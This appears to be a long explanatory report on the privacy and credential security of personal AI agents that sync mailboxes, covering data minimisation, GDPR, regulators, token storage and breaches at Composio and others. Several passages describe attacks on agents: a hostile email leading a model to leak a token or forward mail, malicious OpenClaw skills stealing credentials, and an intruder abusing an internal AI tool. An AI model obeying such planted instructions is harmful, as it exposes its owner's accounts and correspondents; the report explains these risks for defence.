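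### Periods, folders, filters and deletion dates

The first sync often supplies most of what the store holds, depending on how far back it reaches. It might import ten years of mail at once, while later syncs add a few dozen messages a day. The start date of the oldest open project is a sensible limit. If no such date exists, the owner can start from today and see what is missing.

Selecting folders is the easiest way to limit collection to a purpose, since many people already sort mail by project. Choosing which fields to copy takes more thought. A project summary usually needs only the date, sender and new text of each message. Quoted earlier messages repeat text already in the store, signatures add phone numbers, and attachments can contain any kind of data.

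OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* asks the makers of ChatGPT plugins to return only the data the current prompt requires.

The choice of which data to collect depends partly on the options the agent offers. As of May 2026, OpenHuman's *Privacy & Security* lists three limits on its background sync: the scope the owner granted, a minimum interval between syncs and a daily cap on requests. Only the scope affects which data is collected, and for Gmail it covers the whole mailbox. The other two limits affect how fast the data arrives.

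Filtering reduces what the store holds only if it happens before the program writes to disk. OpenHuman's scoring, as its developers described it in May 2026, doesn't do this, because a chunk that fails the score stays in the database. Rules based on senders and labels are predictable and take little compute, and a pattern search can catch card and identity numbers, but recognising that a friend's message is about an illness takes a model. The AEPD suggests combining small language models with fixed patterns for such checks. A small model can run on the owner's device, so the message doesn't have to leave it to be checked, but the model will miss some cases.

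The last choice is how long to keep the copy. The AEPD recommends separate deadlines for different categories of data, and automatic expiry for unused entries. An owner might keep project mail until three months after the project ends and daily digests for thirty days. Disconnecting an account does not replace a deadline. When an owner revokes a connection in OpenHuman, copying stops at the next scheduled run, but everything already copied stays. The owner has to delete that data separately, including the summaries.

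### People who wrote to the owner

A mailbox consists mostly of other people's writing. The owner approves the agent's access on Google's page, but the people who wrote the emails, such as a sister writing about her marriage, haven't agreed to it and probably don't know the agent exists.

The GDPR does not apply to much of this data collection. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a person's purely personal or household activities, and the introductory recitals give correspondence and address books as examples. A person whose agent organises family mail on a home computer would usually seem to fall under this household exemption.

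The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption did not cover a church volunteer in Sweden who described her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. Neither case concerned software that copies a mailbox and passes parts of it to a model company, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a personal agent. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its guide but notes that such use may also carry legal duties.

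Companies that supply the agent or run its servers can't rely on their customer's household exemption. According to its recitals, the regulation applies to those who provide the means for household processing. If a company's servers summarise an email from a customer's friend, the company has duties towards that friend.

The exemption doesn't cover work accounts. The employer normally decides why and how the organisation uses its customers' and employees' data, and an employee who connects a personal agent makes that decision without authority. The ICO warns that employees who try out agents in their daily work may quickly end up processing personal data in ways nobody anticipated. The employer also can't apply its deletion rules to a copy on a home computer. Self-employed people bear the organisation's duties themselves.

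Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to data on health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other matters. It prohibits processing such data unless a specific condition applies. Explicit consent is one condition, but correspondents who don't know about the agent haven't given it. The ICO points out that an agent may also infer such facts from ordinary data, such as a pregnancy from a shopping list.

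Article 9 does not list bank and card details, but Biéchy and colleagues classify them as sensitive because other laws protect them. A fraudster can use these details immediately, so they deserve the same care as the data Article 9 lists.

For most owners, it is practical to leave mail from doctors, insurers, banks and lawyers out of the copy and look it up when needed. A sender filter works well for this mail, but it misses sensitive details in mail from other people, such as a client's mention of an operation in an apology for a delay.

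### What the authorities have said about agents

Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's overview from March, lists four data protection authorities that had published on agents by then. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published in November 2025. The ICO, the AEPD and Turkey's KVKK followed between January and March 2026. The KVKK is concerned that unforeseen datasets enter the processing and that the scope of the processing changes over time, which is similar to the problem of the agent with no fixed purpose.

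The Dutch authority was the most direct. According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*, it warned on 12 February 2026 against using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents because users give them full access to their computers, including email, files and online services. It saw major risks of data breaches and account takeovers. An official answer to parliamentary questions, published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), also says that things can go wrong with broad access to many apps and sources.

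Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large American companies in Europe. Its September 2026 report describes contacts with five companies about launching agents in the EU. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the only common theme so far was that the companies had not made clear how their agents process personal data. Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) adds that the commission reviewed about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, and credits these reviews with improvements in data minimisation and other areas.

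Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, wrote on 24 November 2026 that its call for evidence had closed the week before and that it would publish guidance for agents in spring 2027. He added that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, had just adopted a resolution on privacy in agents. Until the guidance appears, the ICO expects companies to build privacy into consumer agents from the outset, and says it will act against those that rush products to market without meaningful user controls.

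Egemenoglu's list includes no American authority. California's privacy law requires businesses above a certain size to keep data collection proportionate to its purpose, but it doesn't apply to a person who runs an agent at home. For American owners, the rules that services such as Google set for developers may matter more day to day.

Nearly all official guidance addresses organisations. The ICO's report assumes that most people will get their assistants from a company, which then has the duties. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home and connects it to Gmail makes many of the decisions that the guidance assigns to a company, usually without legal advice.

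### A mailbox of 50,000 messages

Suppose a self-employed architect has 50,000 messages from the past ten years, averaging 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens. She wants a weekly status report on two building projects. Because this is work, the household exemption doesn't apply, and she writes down the purpose: "to track decisions, deadlines and open questions on these two projects".

She makes four cuts to the 50,000 messages. First, she keeps only the 12,000 that are work correspondence, which leaves out newsletters, receipts, family mail and letters from banks and doctors. Second, she keeps only messages from the 18 months since the older project began. Her work mail has come in at a steady 100 messages a month, so this leaves 1,800. Third, she keeps only messages to or from the fourteen people who work on the two projects, which leaves 600. Finally, she drops attachments, quoted earlier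 messages and signatures. Quotes and signatures make up 60% of the text.

| Cut | Messages left | Tokens left | A question the copy can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 25,000,000 | – |
| Purpose: work mail only | 12,000 | 6,000,000 | When does my car insurance run out? |
| Date: last 18 months | 1,800 | 900,000 | What did I charge for a similar extension in an earlier year? |
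| Sender: 14 people | 600 | 300,000 | Has the new planning officer replied? |
| Field: new text only | 600 | 120,000 | What was the total in the attached quote? |

The copy now holds 1.2% of the messages and about 0.5% of the text, which is short enough for many models to read in full. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested chat histories of about this length and found that reading everything gave more accurate answers than using Mem0's notes. She may not need prepared summaries for a store this small, and skipping them removes one source of error.

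The missing answers are still in Gmail, where the agent can search for them. It will usually be obvious that the copy doesn't cover the first two questions or the one about the quote. The question about the planning officer is more of a problem, because the agent finds no message from the officer in a copy that is supposed to cover the project, and may report that nobody has replied. She can reduce that risk by copying mail from the planning office's whole domain instead of from individual addresses, and by having the agent search Gmail before it reports that something hasn't arrived.

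Even after these cuts, a `gmail.readonly` token lets the agent open all 50,000 messages, and only the program's filters limit it to 600. Those 600 still contain whatever the fourteen people mentioned about their health or families.

The projects bring in about 33 messages a month. If she never deletes any, the store grows by 400 a year and reaches 2,600 after five years, long after both buildings are likely to be finished. If she deletes each message after 18 months, the store stays at about 600, but she loses the record of early decisions on a long project while they still matter. Deleting messages after their project ends suits her purpose better, provided she remembers to tell the agent when a project has ended.

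## Storing the credentials for connected accounts

An agent's filters can limit what it copies to two projects, but they don't limit what its mailbox token can access. That token has to be stored for as long as the agent runs. It can be kept in an ordinary file on the owner's computer, in the operating system's keychain, or with a token broker, a company that stores many users' tokens and makes requests to their accounts on an agent's behalf. The choice affects who can steal the token and how many other people's tokens could be stolen with it.

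### Why background sync needs standing access

Access tokens commonly expire after an hour, according to *Store OAuth credentials*, a guide from Nylas, a company that connects applications to mailboxes. A sync that runs around the clock therefore needs about 24 access tokens a day for each account. The owner can't approve new ones while asleep, but the sync can use a refresh token to get them, so a single approval can keep it running for months.

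An agent that searches accounts only while its owner is using it doesn't need a refresh token if the owner is willing to sign in again every hour. Few people would accept that, so live search usually relies on standing access too.

Anyone who reads a raw refresh token can call Gmail directly for as long as the token stays valid, according to Nylas' *Store OAuth tokens securely*. They may also need the application's ID and secret, but every copy of a desktop program contains them.

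Changing an account's password may not disable a stolen token. Trend Micro, a security company, says that OAuth tokens need no password, survive password changes, often carry broad scopes and are rarely reviewed after the first approval. But Google's developer documentation says that a password change cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes, though it doesn't say the same of tokens for Drive or Calendar alone. For work accounts in Microsoft's Entra system, Everywan lists five events that can end a session before its token expires. A password change is one of them, but an infected computer is not. An owner who suspects a theft should revoke the agent's access at each service as well as change the password.

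Some services use an API key instead of OAuth. The key is a long secret string that the owner generates in the service's settings and pastes into the agent. It often has no expiry date and may grant full access to the account.

### A plain file on the owner's computer

Saving credentials as plain text is the easiest option for a developer. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many connectors for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to outside tools, stored long-term keys this way, often in files that every user of the machine could read. Restricting a file to its owner keeps out other users, but any program the owner runs, including malware and the agent itself, can still open it.

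As of May 2026, OpenClaw still accepted credentials in plain text, and its developers warned that the agent could read them from any file it could inspect. Owners could replace them one at a time with a "SecretRef", a pointer to a secret stored elsewhere. OpenClaw looks up the secret at startup and holds it in memory. This protects the owner only after every plaintext copy is gone, including copies in backups. SecretRefs also exclude OAuth refresh tokens, which matter most for background sync. This is probably because SecretRefs are read-only, while some services issue a new refresh token at each use, which the program has to save. For such credentials, the developers recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the system or putting the credentials behind a separate proxy.

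The agent's add-ons can also read the file. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 in which attackers uploaded malicious "skills" to OpenClaw's public registry. Researchers first found 341 of them and later more than 800, about a fifth of the registry. Nearly all targeted the single file where OpenClaw then kept its credentials, and some sent the contents to an outside server. Keys that owners had deleted remained in backup files. Auth0 has an interest in the diagnosis because it sells a rival way of storing tokens, but it was clearly a flaw that every skill could read every credential. A calendar add-on, for example, could also take a GitHub token.

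An infostealer, malware that searches a computer for credentials and valuable files to send to an attacker, can get the same files without any add-on. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported a live infection in which one had copied an OpenClaw user's configuration. The malware collected files by extension and folder name, and it took `.openclaw` among other folders even though it had no routine specific to OpenClaw.

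The malware took the owner's email address and a gateway token, which a program uses to connect to that copy of OpenClaw. Hudson Rock notes that a thief could use the token from elsewhere if the owner had left OpenClaw's port open to the network. The malware also took the private key with which the device signs its messages, which might let the thief pose as the owner's device. It also took the agent's persona file and its memory files, which probably held notes on the owner's messages and appointments.

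Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had used these files, and it did not list email refresh tokens among them. But a thief who can give an agent orders doesn't need an email token, because the agent already has access to the mailbox.

### The operating system's keychain

A keychain is an encrypted store for secrets that usually unlocks when the user logs in. macOS, Windows and most Linux desktops have one. An agent may use the keychain on some operating systems but not others. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its tokens in the keychain on a Mac but in an ordinary file on Linux and Windows. As of July 2026, a third-party plugin described in OpenClaw's *Native OS Keychain* connected OpenClaw's SecretRefs to the keychains of all three systems.

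If the OpenClaw owner's private key had been in a keychain, a sweep for files would have produced only an encrypted copy. A keychain protects less against malware that runs under the user's account and requests the secret as a normal program would. *macOS Keychain*, a guide for people who write agent skills, explains how such software can read other desktop apps' access and refresh tokens. The system may ask the user to approve the request, but this protects the secret only if the user refuses.

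Browsers face the same problem because they hold session cookies, small pieces of data by which a website recognises someone who has already logged in. A thief who copies the cookie into another browser skips both the password and the two-factor check. Google added stronger encryption for Chrome's sensitive data in 2024, but infostealer developers soon found ways around it, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*.

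In the summer of 2026, thieves used infostealer malware to hijack Claude users' login sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic found several common infostealers behind the thefts, including Vidar, Lumma and RedLine on Windows and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game. Anthropic signed victims out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It told them to remove the malware before doing anything else, because signing out ends a stolen session but leaves the infostealer in place to steal the next one.

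According to Anthropic's email, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), the thieves used up the victims' paid allowance. The email doesn't mention connected accounts, but someone with a logged-in session can generally do what the owner can. If the owner had linked Gmail to Claude, the thief could probably have asked Claude about the owner's emails, and a keychain on the owner's computer would not have prevented that.

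Okta examined one batch of infostealer data from 5,871 infected computers, which criminals had released for free on 2 August 2026 to advertise a subscription. The batch held 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 computers, and 164 of those tokens had not yet expired. It also held 9,829 Google tokens from 4,144 computers, and 94% of those tokens were unexpired. An unexpired token may no longer work if the service or the user has cancelled the session. But if malware steals a live Google session, the thief can use it to get into Gmail, wherever the agent keeps its own token.

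### A token broker

With a broker, the owner's computer doesn't hold the tokens for connected accounts. OpenHuman works this way. As of May 2026, it kept its integration tokens on the company's side and other sensitive tokens in the system keychain. Its connections run through Composio. TinyHumans' *Third-party Integrations (118+)*, part of OpenHuman's documentation, tells users of Composio, "You will not need to think about it."

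To sync mail, the program on the laptop requests new messages from TinyHumans' servers, authenticating with a time-limited token. Those servers pass the request to Composio with TinyHumans' API key and a user ID. Composio finds that user's Gmail token, renews it if it has expired, and sends the request to Google with the token attached. The mail comes back by the same route, and neither the laptop nor the language model ever holds the Gmail token.

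The laptop therefore holds less worth stealing, but an intruder can now also attack two companies that each serve many people. Infostealers can infect the computers of those companies' staff too.

In 2025, Context.ai released a tool that let AI agents act in its users' other applications. According to Trend Micro, the Lumma infostealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It learned only in April, using information from the web hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, and Vercel's settings had let the employee approve this alone.

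According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and read settings in which some of Vercel's customers kept passwords and keys. The customers whose keys leaked had never used Context.ai. Vercel estimates that the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

**The breach of Composio.** On 21 May 2026, Composio disclosed that an attacker had got into its internal systems. In its incident bulletin, Composio (2026) confirmed the theft of 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and 29 connections to other services, about two-thirds of which were its own test accounts. The stolen connections made up about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of around 1.7 million. Composio counted the connections by service, not by app, so the bulletin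 doesn't show whether any belonged to OpenHuman users.

It is less certain that the attacker stole the 5,241 API keys. They were in a cache that the attacker "likely had access to", according to Composio, which cancelled them as a precaution. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) counts them as stolen, for a total of 10,242 compromised credentials, but Composio confirms only about half that number. Unlike the GitHub tokens, these keys identify apps to Composio, and one key can cover many users of an app.

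The attacker got into an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's connectors and used it to reach the systems that repair them. From there, the attacker registered malicious tools and eventually ran their own code in the environment where Composio carries out requests to users' accounts. Composio also found that the attacker had used some employees' Gmail tokens to intercept sign-in links sent by email. Kapoor treats this interception as the start of the attack, but the bulletin doesn't specify whether it happened before or after the attacker got into the AI tool.

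Many services email a link or code to users who want to log in or have forgotten their password. Someone with an agent's token for a mailbox can therefore get into accounts that the owner never connected to the agent, even if the token only allows reading mail.

Composio told Hyperagent, which makes agents, that the breach had also affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers, according to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026). Mintlify, a documentation company, notified its affected customers and ended its Composio integrations.

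Having all the tokens in one place also helped Composio respond. It revoked tokens across about 100 services within days, which its users could hardly have done as quickly one by one. It could not revoke every connection, so it asked app makers to have their users cancel the rest directly.

| | Plain file | Keychain | Token broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can steal the tokens | Malware, a malicious add-on, anyone who finds a backup | Malware that can query the unlocked keychain | An intruder at the broker, or at a company with access to its connections |
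| People affected by one theft | Usually one | Usually one | Potentially every user |
| Who can revoke them | The owner or the service | The owner or the service | The broker in most cases, as well as the owner or the service |

A plain file is the weakest of the three options for an individual. The choice between a keychain and a broker is less clear. A keychain suits someone who maintains their computer well and runs few add-ons, since a mistake at a broker can't expose their tokens. A broker suits someone whose computer is more likely to be infected by an infostealer, provided they accept that they can't inspect the broker's security and may learn of a breach late.

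### How Composio changed its storage

Composio has since described a different design. In its November 2026 list of posts, it presents envelope encryption, hashed API keys and several other measures as part of how it rebuilt credential security after May. *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) explains how these measures worked as of September.

In envelope encryption, one key encrypts the tokens and a second key encrypts the first. Each Composio project, normally one customer's app, has its own key for its users' tokens. Composio encrypts these project keys with a master key, which it keeps in a separate key-management service run by Amazon. Someone who copies the database gets only encrypted tokens and encrypted keys, and a stolen project key can decrypt only that project's tokens.

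This protects one app's users from a leak at another app, but not necessarily from each other. If TinyHumans keeps all OpenHuman users in one project, a single project key covers them all. O'Leary recommends that businesses with their own customers create a separate project for each one, but the app maker decides whether to do so.

Encryption also can't protect a token while Composio is using it, because the system has to decrypt the token for each request. In May, the attacker was running code where Composio handles those requests. Composio now handles each request in a temporary container that keeps no credentials and disappears afterwards, so an intruder in one container would find at most the token for that request. An intruder with control of the whole process could do more. Background sync increases the exposure, because an account that syncs every 20 or 40 minutes has its token decrypted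 at least once an hour, even when its owner is asleep.

Composio also stopped giving tokens to apps. Before the breach, its API could return access tokens to an app that turned masking off, so someone who stole an API key might have been able to collect the tokens behind it. Now an app sends its request to Composio, which attaches the token and returns only the result. Someone with a stolen API key may still be able to send requests this way. Composio lets app makers restrict each key to known IP addresses, which stops a thief working from another address but not one who has broken into the app maker's servers.

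O'Leary writes that Composio stores only hashes of its API keys, scrambled forms that let the company check a key but not recover it. Composio's *Security*, also from September, describes the keys as encrypted, which would mean the company could recover them. It also says that Composio hides account tokens "by default", whereas O'Leary says the interface never returns them. The wording may just be imprecise, but an app maker should ask which account is correct.

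An outside firm, AppSecure, tested the web app and programming interfaces, and O'Leary reports that Composio fixed every finding rated critical or high. The strongest option lets a business hold the master key, so it can make every stored credential unreadable without waiting for Composio. Composio sets this up with each customer individually. An OpenHuman user can't request it for six personal accounts, so TinyHumans would have to request it.

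### What the other safeguards leave open

Keeping tokens out of the model's context is worthwhile with or without a broker. Composio's *Per-User OAuth for AI Agents* explains that a hostile email could cause the model to send someone a token that is in its context. A model that never sees the token can't reveal it, but it can still misuse the access, for example by forwarding a message, because the software behind it attaches the token to whatever request the model makes.

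Narrow scopes limit what an attacker can access with a stolen token. The clearest argument for using them is the Vercel employee who granted "Allow All". They help less with Gmail, because even a read-only token exposes any sign-in links in the mailbox. The `gmail.metadata` scope hides those links but still exposes subject lines, where some services put login codes.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen access token. If a thief copies one with 40 minutes left, it stops working after 40 minutes. But a background sync also has to keep a refresh token, and a thief who takes both can keep getting new access tokens. Lifetimes also vary. Most of the tokens Okta examined in one common format lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but tokens in that format can last for months or years.

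Binding a token to a device addresses theft more directly. The device holds a private key and uses it to prove its identity, so a copied token doesn't work on another computer. Okta describes one version for browser sessions, which Chrome 145 for Windows can support, and another for OAuth tokens. Both will have limited use until more websites and services support them. Malware can still use a bound session from the infected computer. The private key must also be stored where malware can't copy it. OpenClaw kept its device key in a file, so the infostealer in Hudson Rock's case took the key along with the gateway token.

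A separate account, such as a second Gmail account for forwarded project mail, limits the damage even if all other protections fail. The owner should not use the second address to log in to other services or recover passwords, and the forwarding filter should leave out sign-in messages. Running the agent under its own user account on the computer, or on a separate machine, also keeps it away from the owner's browser sessions and other files. This takes more setup, and the owner has to install updates in a second place.

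### One user with six connections

Suppose a freelance web developer connects Gmail, Slack, GitHub, Notion, Dropbox and Stripe to an agent. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, she installs a free program that contains an infostealer. She notices on Monday at 9 a.m., 63 hours later, and revokes all six accounts' credentials at once.

If the agent kept its tokens in a plain file, the thief has all six. If they are refresh tokens or keys that don't expire, the thief has 63 hours of access to each account, or 378 hours in total. If the thief had copied only access tokens that expire within an hour, the total would have been at most six hours.

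If the tokens are stored in a keychain, a simple file sweep gets none of the six, but malware that can query the unlocked keychain gets all of them, and the total is again 378 hours.

With a broker, the thief finds no account tokens on the user's laptop but may find the token that connects the agent's program to its maker's servers. If that token lasts a day and the servers accept it from another computer, the thief can use all six accounts for up to 24 hours. If the malware is still on the laptop when the token expires, it can steal the replacement too.

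In all three cases, the infostealer also steals her browser sessions. If she was logged in to Gmail in that browser, the thief may not need anything from the agent.

Now suppose her laptop is clean and the broker has a breach like Composio's. If thieves took 0.3% of connections at random, the chance that they took at least one of her six would be 1 − 0.997⁶, or about 1.8%. But 99% of the connections stolen from Composio were to GitHub, so in a similar breach the risk to her GitHub account would be much higher than 1.8%, and the risk to each of her other five much lower.

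Even if the thieves took nothing of hers, she would have to reconnect Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Notion, because Composio revoked the tokens for those services. She would also have to cancel access to Dropbox and Stripe herself, because Composio did not list them among the services whose tokens it revoked.

She could also keep the broker but connect less of her data. In the last row of the table, she leaves out Dropbox and Stripe and gives the agent a second Gmail account that holds only project mail.

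| Arrangement | Infostealer on her laptop | Breach at the broker | Who revokes after a breach like Composio's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | All 6 tokens | No effect | – |
| Keychain | None or all 6, depending on the malware | No effect | – |
| Broker, 6 connections | No account tokens, but possibly use of all 6 accounts | Up to 6 tokens | The broker for 4, she for 2 |
| Broker, 4 connections and a second Gmail account | No account tokens, but possibly use of 4 accounts | Up to 4 tokens, none for her main mailbox | The broker for all 4 |

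Replacing the main mailbox probably protects her more than dropping Dropbox and Stripe does. A thief with a token for her main Gmail account could request sign-in links or password resets from other services and read them as they arrived. Two-factor authentication through an app or a physical key would block many of those attempts, but the thief could read any code sent by email.

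## Protecting the local store and tracing what leaves the device

A thief without any account tokens can still read the owner's mail if the agent's copy of it is exposed. How exposed that copy is depends partly on whether the agent's maker uses "local" to describe where the agent stores data or where it processes it. OpenHuman stores its memory on the owner's computer, but by default it sends much of the text elsewhere for processing.

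### What local storage achieves

Local storage means TinyHumans doesn't need a central database of its users' mail. An intruder on its servers might see messages passing through but wouldn't find years of everyone's correspondence. To collect a thousand users' stores, a thief has to get into a thousand computers. Infostealers do work on that scale, as Okta's batch of 5,871 infected machines showed, but each infection exposes only one household.

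Google still keeps the original messages in its central mail database. The local store avoids creating a second central database, which would be more revealing than Google's because it would combine mail with chat, documents and summaries about particular people.

The owner can also open the files, search them with ordinary tools and move them to another computer, while a cloud agent's user has only whatever export the company offers.

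### One email and everyone who handles it

The client's email about moving the meeting to Thursday reaches Google at 9:05, and OpenHuman requests new mail at 9:20. In the May 2026 version, the email then travels to the laptop through Composio and TinyHumans' server, so both companies handle the full text before the local store has a copy.

After saving the email, the program by default sends the chunk of text from the laptop to TinyHumans' server to get an embedding. When the buffer for that Gmail label fills, it sends the chunk again so that a model can summarise it. TinyHumans forwards model calls to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If the client is mentioned often enough to have a topic tree, a model has to write another summary.

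An admitted email therefore leaves the laptop at least twice before the owner asks anything, and once more for every answer that draws on its text. Encryption protects it from eavesdroppers in transit, but the servers that receive it have to decrypt it.

| Party | When it handles the email | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Google | On arrival | The original, until the owner deletes it |
| Composio | At each fetch | The full content in its logs, for up to a year by default |
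| TinyHumans' server | At each fetch and each model call | Temporary data for up to 30 days, under its February 2026 policy |
| Model provider | For embeddings, summaries and answers | Whatever its terms with TinyHumans allow |
| The laptop's disk | From the first sync | The chunk, a Markdown file and any summaries |
| Backups | At the next backup | Copies of all of these, including files the owner has since deleted |

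OpenHuman shortens long links and removes repetition before a model reads any text. This reduces cost and waiting time by up to 80%, according to a June 2026 copy of its project page. But details such as a client's name and the reason for moving a meeting would normally remain in the text.

OpenClaw can involve fewer companies, because an owner can connect it directly to Gmail and to Anthropic's models without going through an agent maker's server. But if the agent reports the email through Telegram, the alert's text also passes through Telegram's servers.

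### OpenHuman's privacy claims in May 2026

In its May documentation, OpenHuman promised that "your raw source data never leaves your machine". It said that scoring and summary-building run inside the local program, and that a model receives only what the agent retrieves to answer a question. But in a document from the same month, TinyHumans said that embeddings and summary-building go through the company's server unless the owner has turned on an option called Local AI. In that document, it also promised that raw data stays on the device unless the owner sends it in a chat message.

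The claim that data "never leaves" was false on the default settings, because data was sent off the device. Read charitably, the claim may mean that the local program decides when each step happens and stores the results, which is true. TinyHumans may well also keep no archive of users' mail on its servers, as the May documentation claims elsewhere.

Voice recordings have the same problem. The May privacy documentation lists audio buffers among the data that stays on the machine, but OpenHuman's *Local AI (optional)* lists speech recognition as a cloud service. Even if the recording stays on the laptop as a file, its content has to reach a server to be transcribed.

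The local AI option brings OpenHuman closer to its promise. It runs models on the laptop through a separate program, Ollama, and has a switch for each kind of work, all off by default. The settings include ready-made combinations, but their names don't make clear how much data still leaves the laptop. "Embeddings only", for example, keeps the text on the laptop for the embedding step, but every admitted email is still sent out for summarising. The developers say summary-building can run locally, yet their list of individual switches includes embeddings and three background loops but none for summaries. An owner should check the status display to see what is actually running on the device.

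A more serious weakness is that OpenHuman sends requests to the remote provider when it can't reach the local model. This fallback is sensible for a chat assistant, but for someone who turned on Local AI to keep mail on their device, a crash in Ollama could send the mail out without any visible sign. Users can test for this by quitting Ollama, syncing some unimportant documents and waiting. If new summaries still appear, a model elsewhere wrote them.

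Local processing also has drawbacks. In May, the default summary model was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which takes up about 700 megabytes. It is tiny by current standards and will probably write worse summaries than a large cloud model, though owners can choose a different one. OpenHuman recommends at least 8 gigabytes of RAM, and ideally 16.

The number of connected sources is a poor guide to the privacy benefit of Local AI, because a single mailbox can contain ten years of letters from a doctor. The developers still advise against Local AI for people with only a few sources, because they say the benefit is small.

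The May version used cloud models for demanding questions even when every memory task ran on the laptop, so asking about the client's email would send the relevant passages off the device. By late May, TinyHumans listed chat and reasoning among the tasks an owner could explicitly assign to a local model. The June project page also describes a direct mode, in which the owner connects to Composio with their own key instead of going through TinyHumans.

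| Set-up | Composio handles | TinyHumans' server handles | Model provider handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | All fetched mail | All fetched mail, plus text for embeddings, summaries and answers | Text for embeddings, summaries and answers |
| Memory work on the laptop | All fetched mail | All fetched mail, plus text for most answers | Text for most answers |
| Memory work and chat on the laptop, direct mode | All fetched mail | No mail in normal use | Nothing, unless the program falls back to a remote model |

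The last set-up is close to what many people would call a local agent, but it still depends on a broker, and some live notifications stop working unless the owner hosts the endpoint that receives them.

### How the wording changed

TinyHumans has described OpenHuman's privacy in several incompatible ways, partly because the product changed. OpenHuman's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 2 February, states that the service processes content only when the user explicitly instructs it to. A sync that runs every twenty minutes doesn't fit that description. The policy also allows for outside companies that run AI models, but TinyHumans' later promises about raw data omit these companies.

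In March, OpenHuman's *Architecture* described a program that compressed data on the device, discarded the original, and sent only metadata and summaries to the server. In April, OpenHuman called this "zero-knowledge intelligence" and said the program did nothing with connected accounts until the user asked for something.

"Zero-knowledge" usually refers to a service whose operator can't read its users' data. The April design did not meet that standard, because the server processed summaries, which can reveal as much as the emails they summarize. For example, a summary might record that a client postponed a meeting for chemotherapy.

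By May, the program was keeping the full text and fetching more around the clock, so the laptop held far more than it would have under the March design. It is less clear how that data was protected. According to the April documentation, all sensitive local data would be encrypted, with the keys in the system keychain. The May version mentions encrypted connections and keychain storage for tokens, but no encrypted database. The June project page again describes workflow data as "encrypted locally". It is unclear what that covers, but it can't do much to protect the Markdown files, because if Obsidian can open them as ordinary text, so can any other program with the same access.

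The June page is the most accurate of these descriptions. Readers learn near the top that the memory is on their machine but that signing in, choosing models, searching the web and connecting accounts use hosted services by default. OpenHuman later added a Privacy Mode. Before relying on it, an owner should check whether it covers each of fetching, embeddings, summaries and chat, since the text can leave the device through any of them.

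### A year of logs at the broker

The mail also passes through Composio, which is easy to overlook because Composio mainly manages tokens. When Composio's breach came to light in May 2026, Hyperagent disabled every integration that used Composio so that no more data would flow through it.

By default, Composio's execution logs include the full content of requests and responses, and Composio keeps them for up to a year, as O'Leary wrote in September 2026. The logs therefore contain the mail that an agent fetches through Composio and the messages it sends.

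Suppose the client's email arrives on 1 October. The next day the owner deletes it from Gmail and from the laptop, along with every summary that mentions it. If the default applies, a copy can stay in Composio's logs until the following October. A first sync that imports 50,000 old messages could put copies of all of them in those logs.

App makers can stop Composio from storing the content of new calls by selecting "Don't store data" in their project's settings. Composio still records which tool ran, when and for which user. Older logs remain until they expire. Files that Composio stages for a request have a separate 24-hour limit.

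For most OpenHuman users, the Composio project belongs to TinyHumans, which controls its logging setting. TinyHumans doesn't specify which setting it uses in its May privacy documentation or on its June project page. In its February policy, it promises to delete temporary data within 30 days and describes outside providers as acting on its behalf. A year of email in Composio's logs would be hard to reconcile with that policy, so TinyHumans should either have turned logging off or explain why the policy doesn't apply. Users can ask TinyHumans which setting it uses. Those who use direct mode have their own project and can change the setting themselves, preferably before the first sync.

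Composio's cloud service runs in the United States, which may matter to someone in Europe whose correspondence includes clients' personal data.

### Other programs under the same login

On a desktop computer, a program generally runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so a game, a PDF converter and an agent running under one login can usually read one another's files. macOS puts extra checks on some folders, such as Documents, but not normally on a hidden folder in the home directory.

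Agent developers often openly accept the risk from other programs running under the owner's account. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25486 · Npm · Openclaw* describes a flaw that let a program controlling a particular local port obtain OpenClaw's access token. The entry treats this as a risk mainly for shared computers, because OpenClaw's security model trusts every local process under the owner's account. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.22.

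Anthropic took a similar position in a dispute described in Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS*. The security company Silverfort objected that other software under the same login could obtain Claude Code's credentials. Anthropic said this was not a vulnerability, but that it was considering tighter access control as an extra layer of defence.

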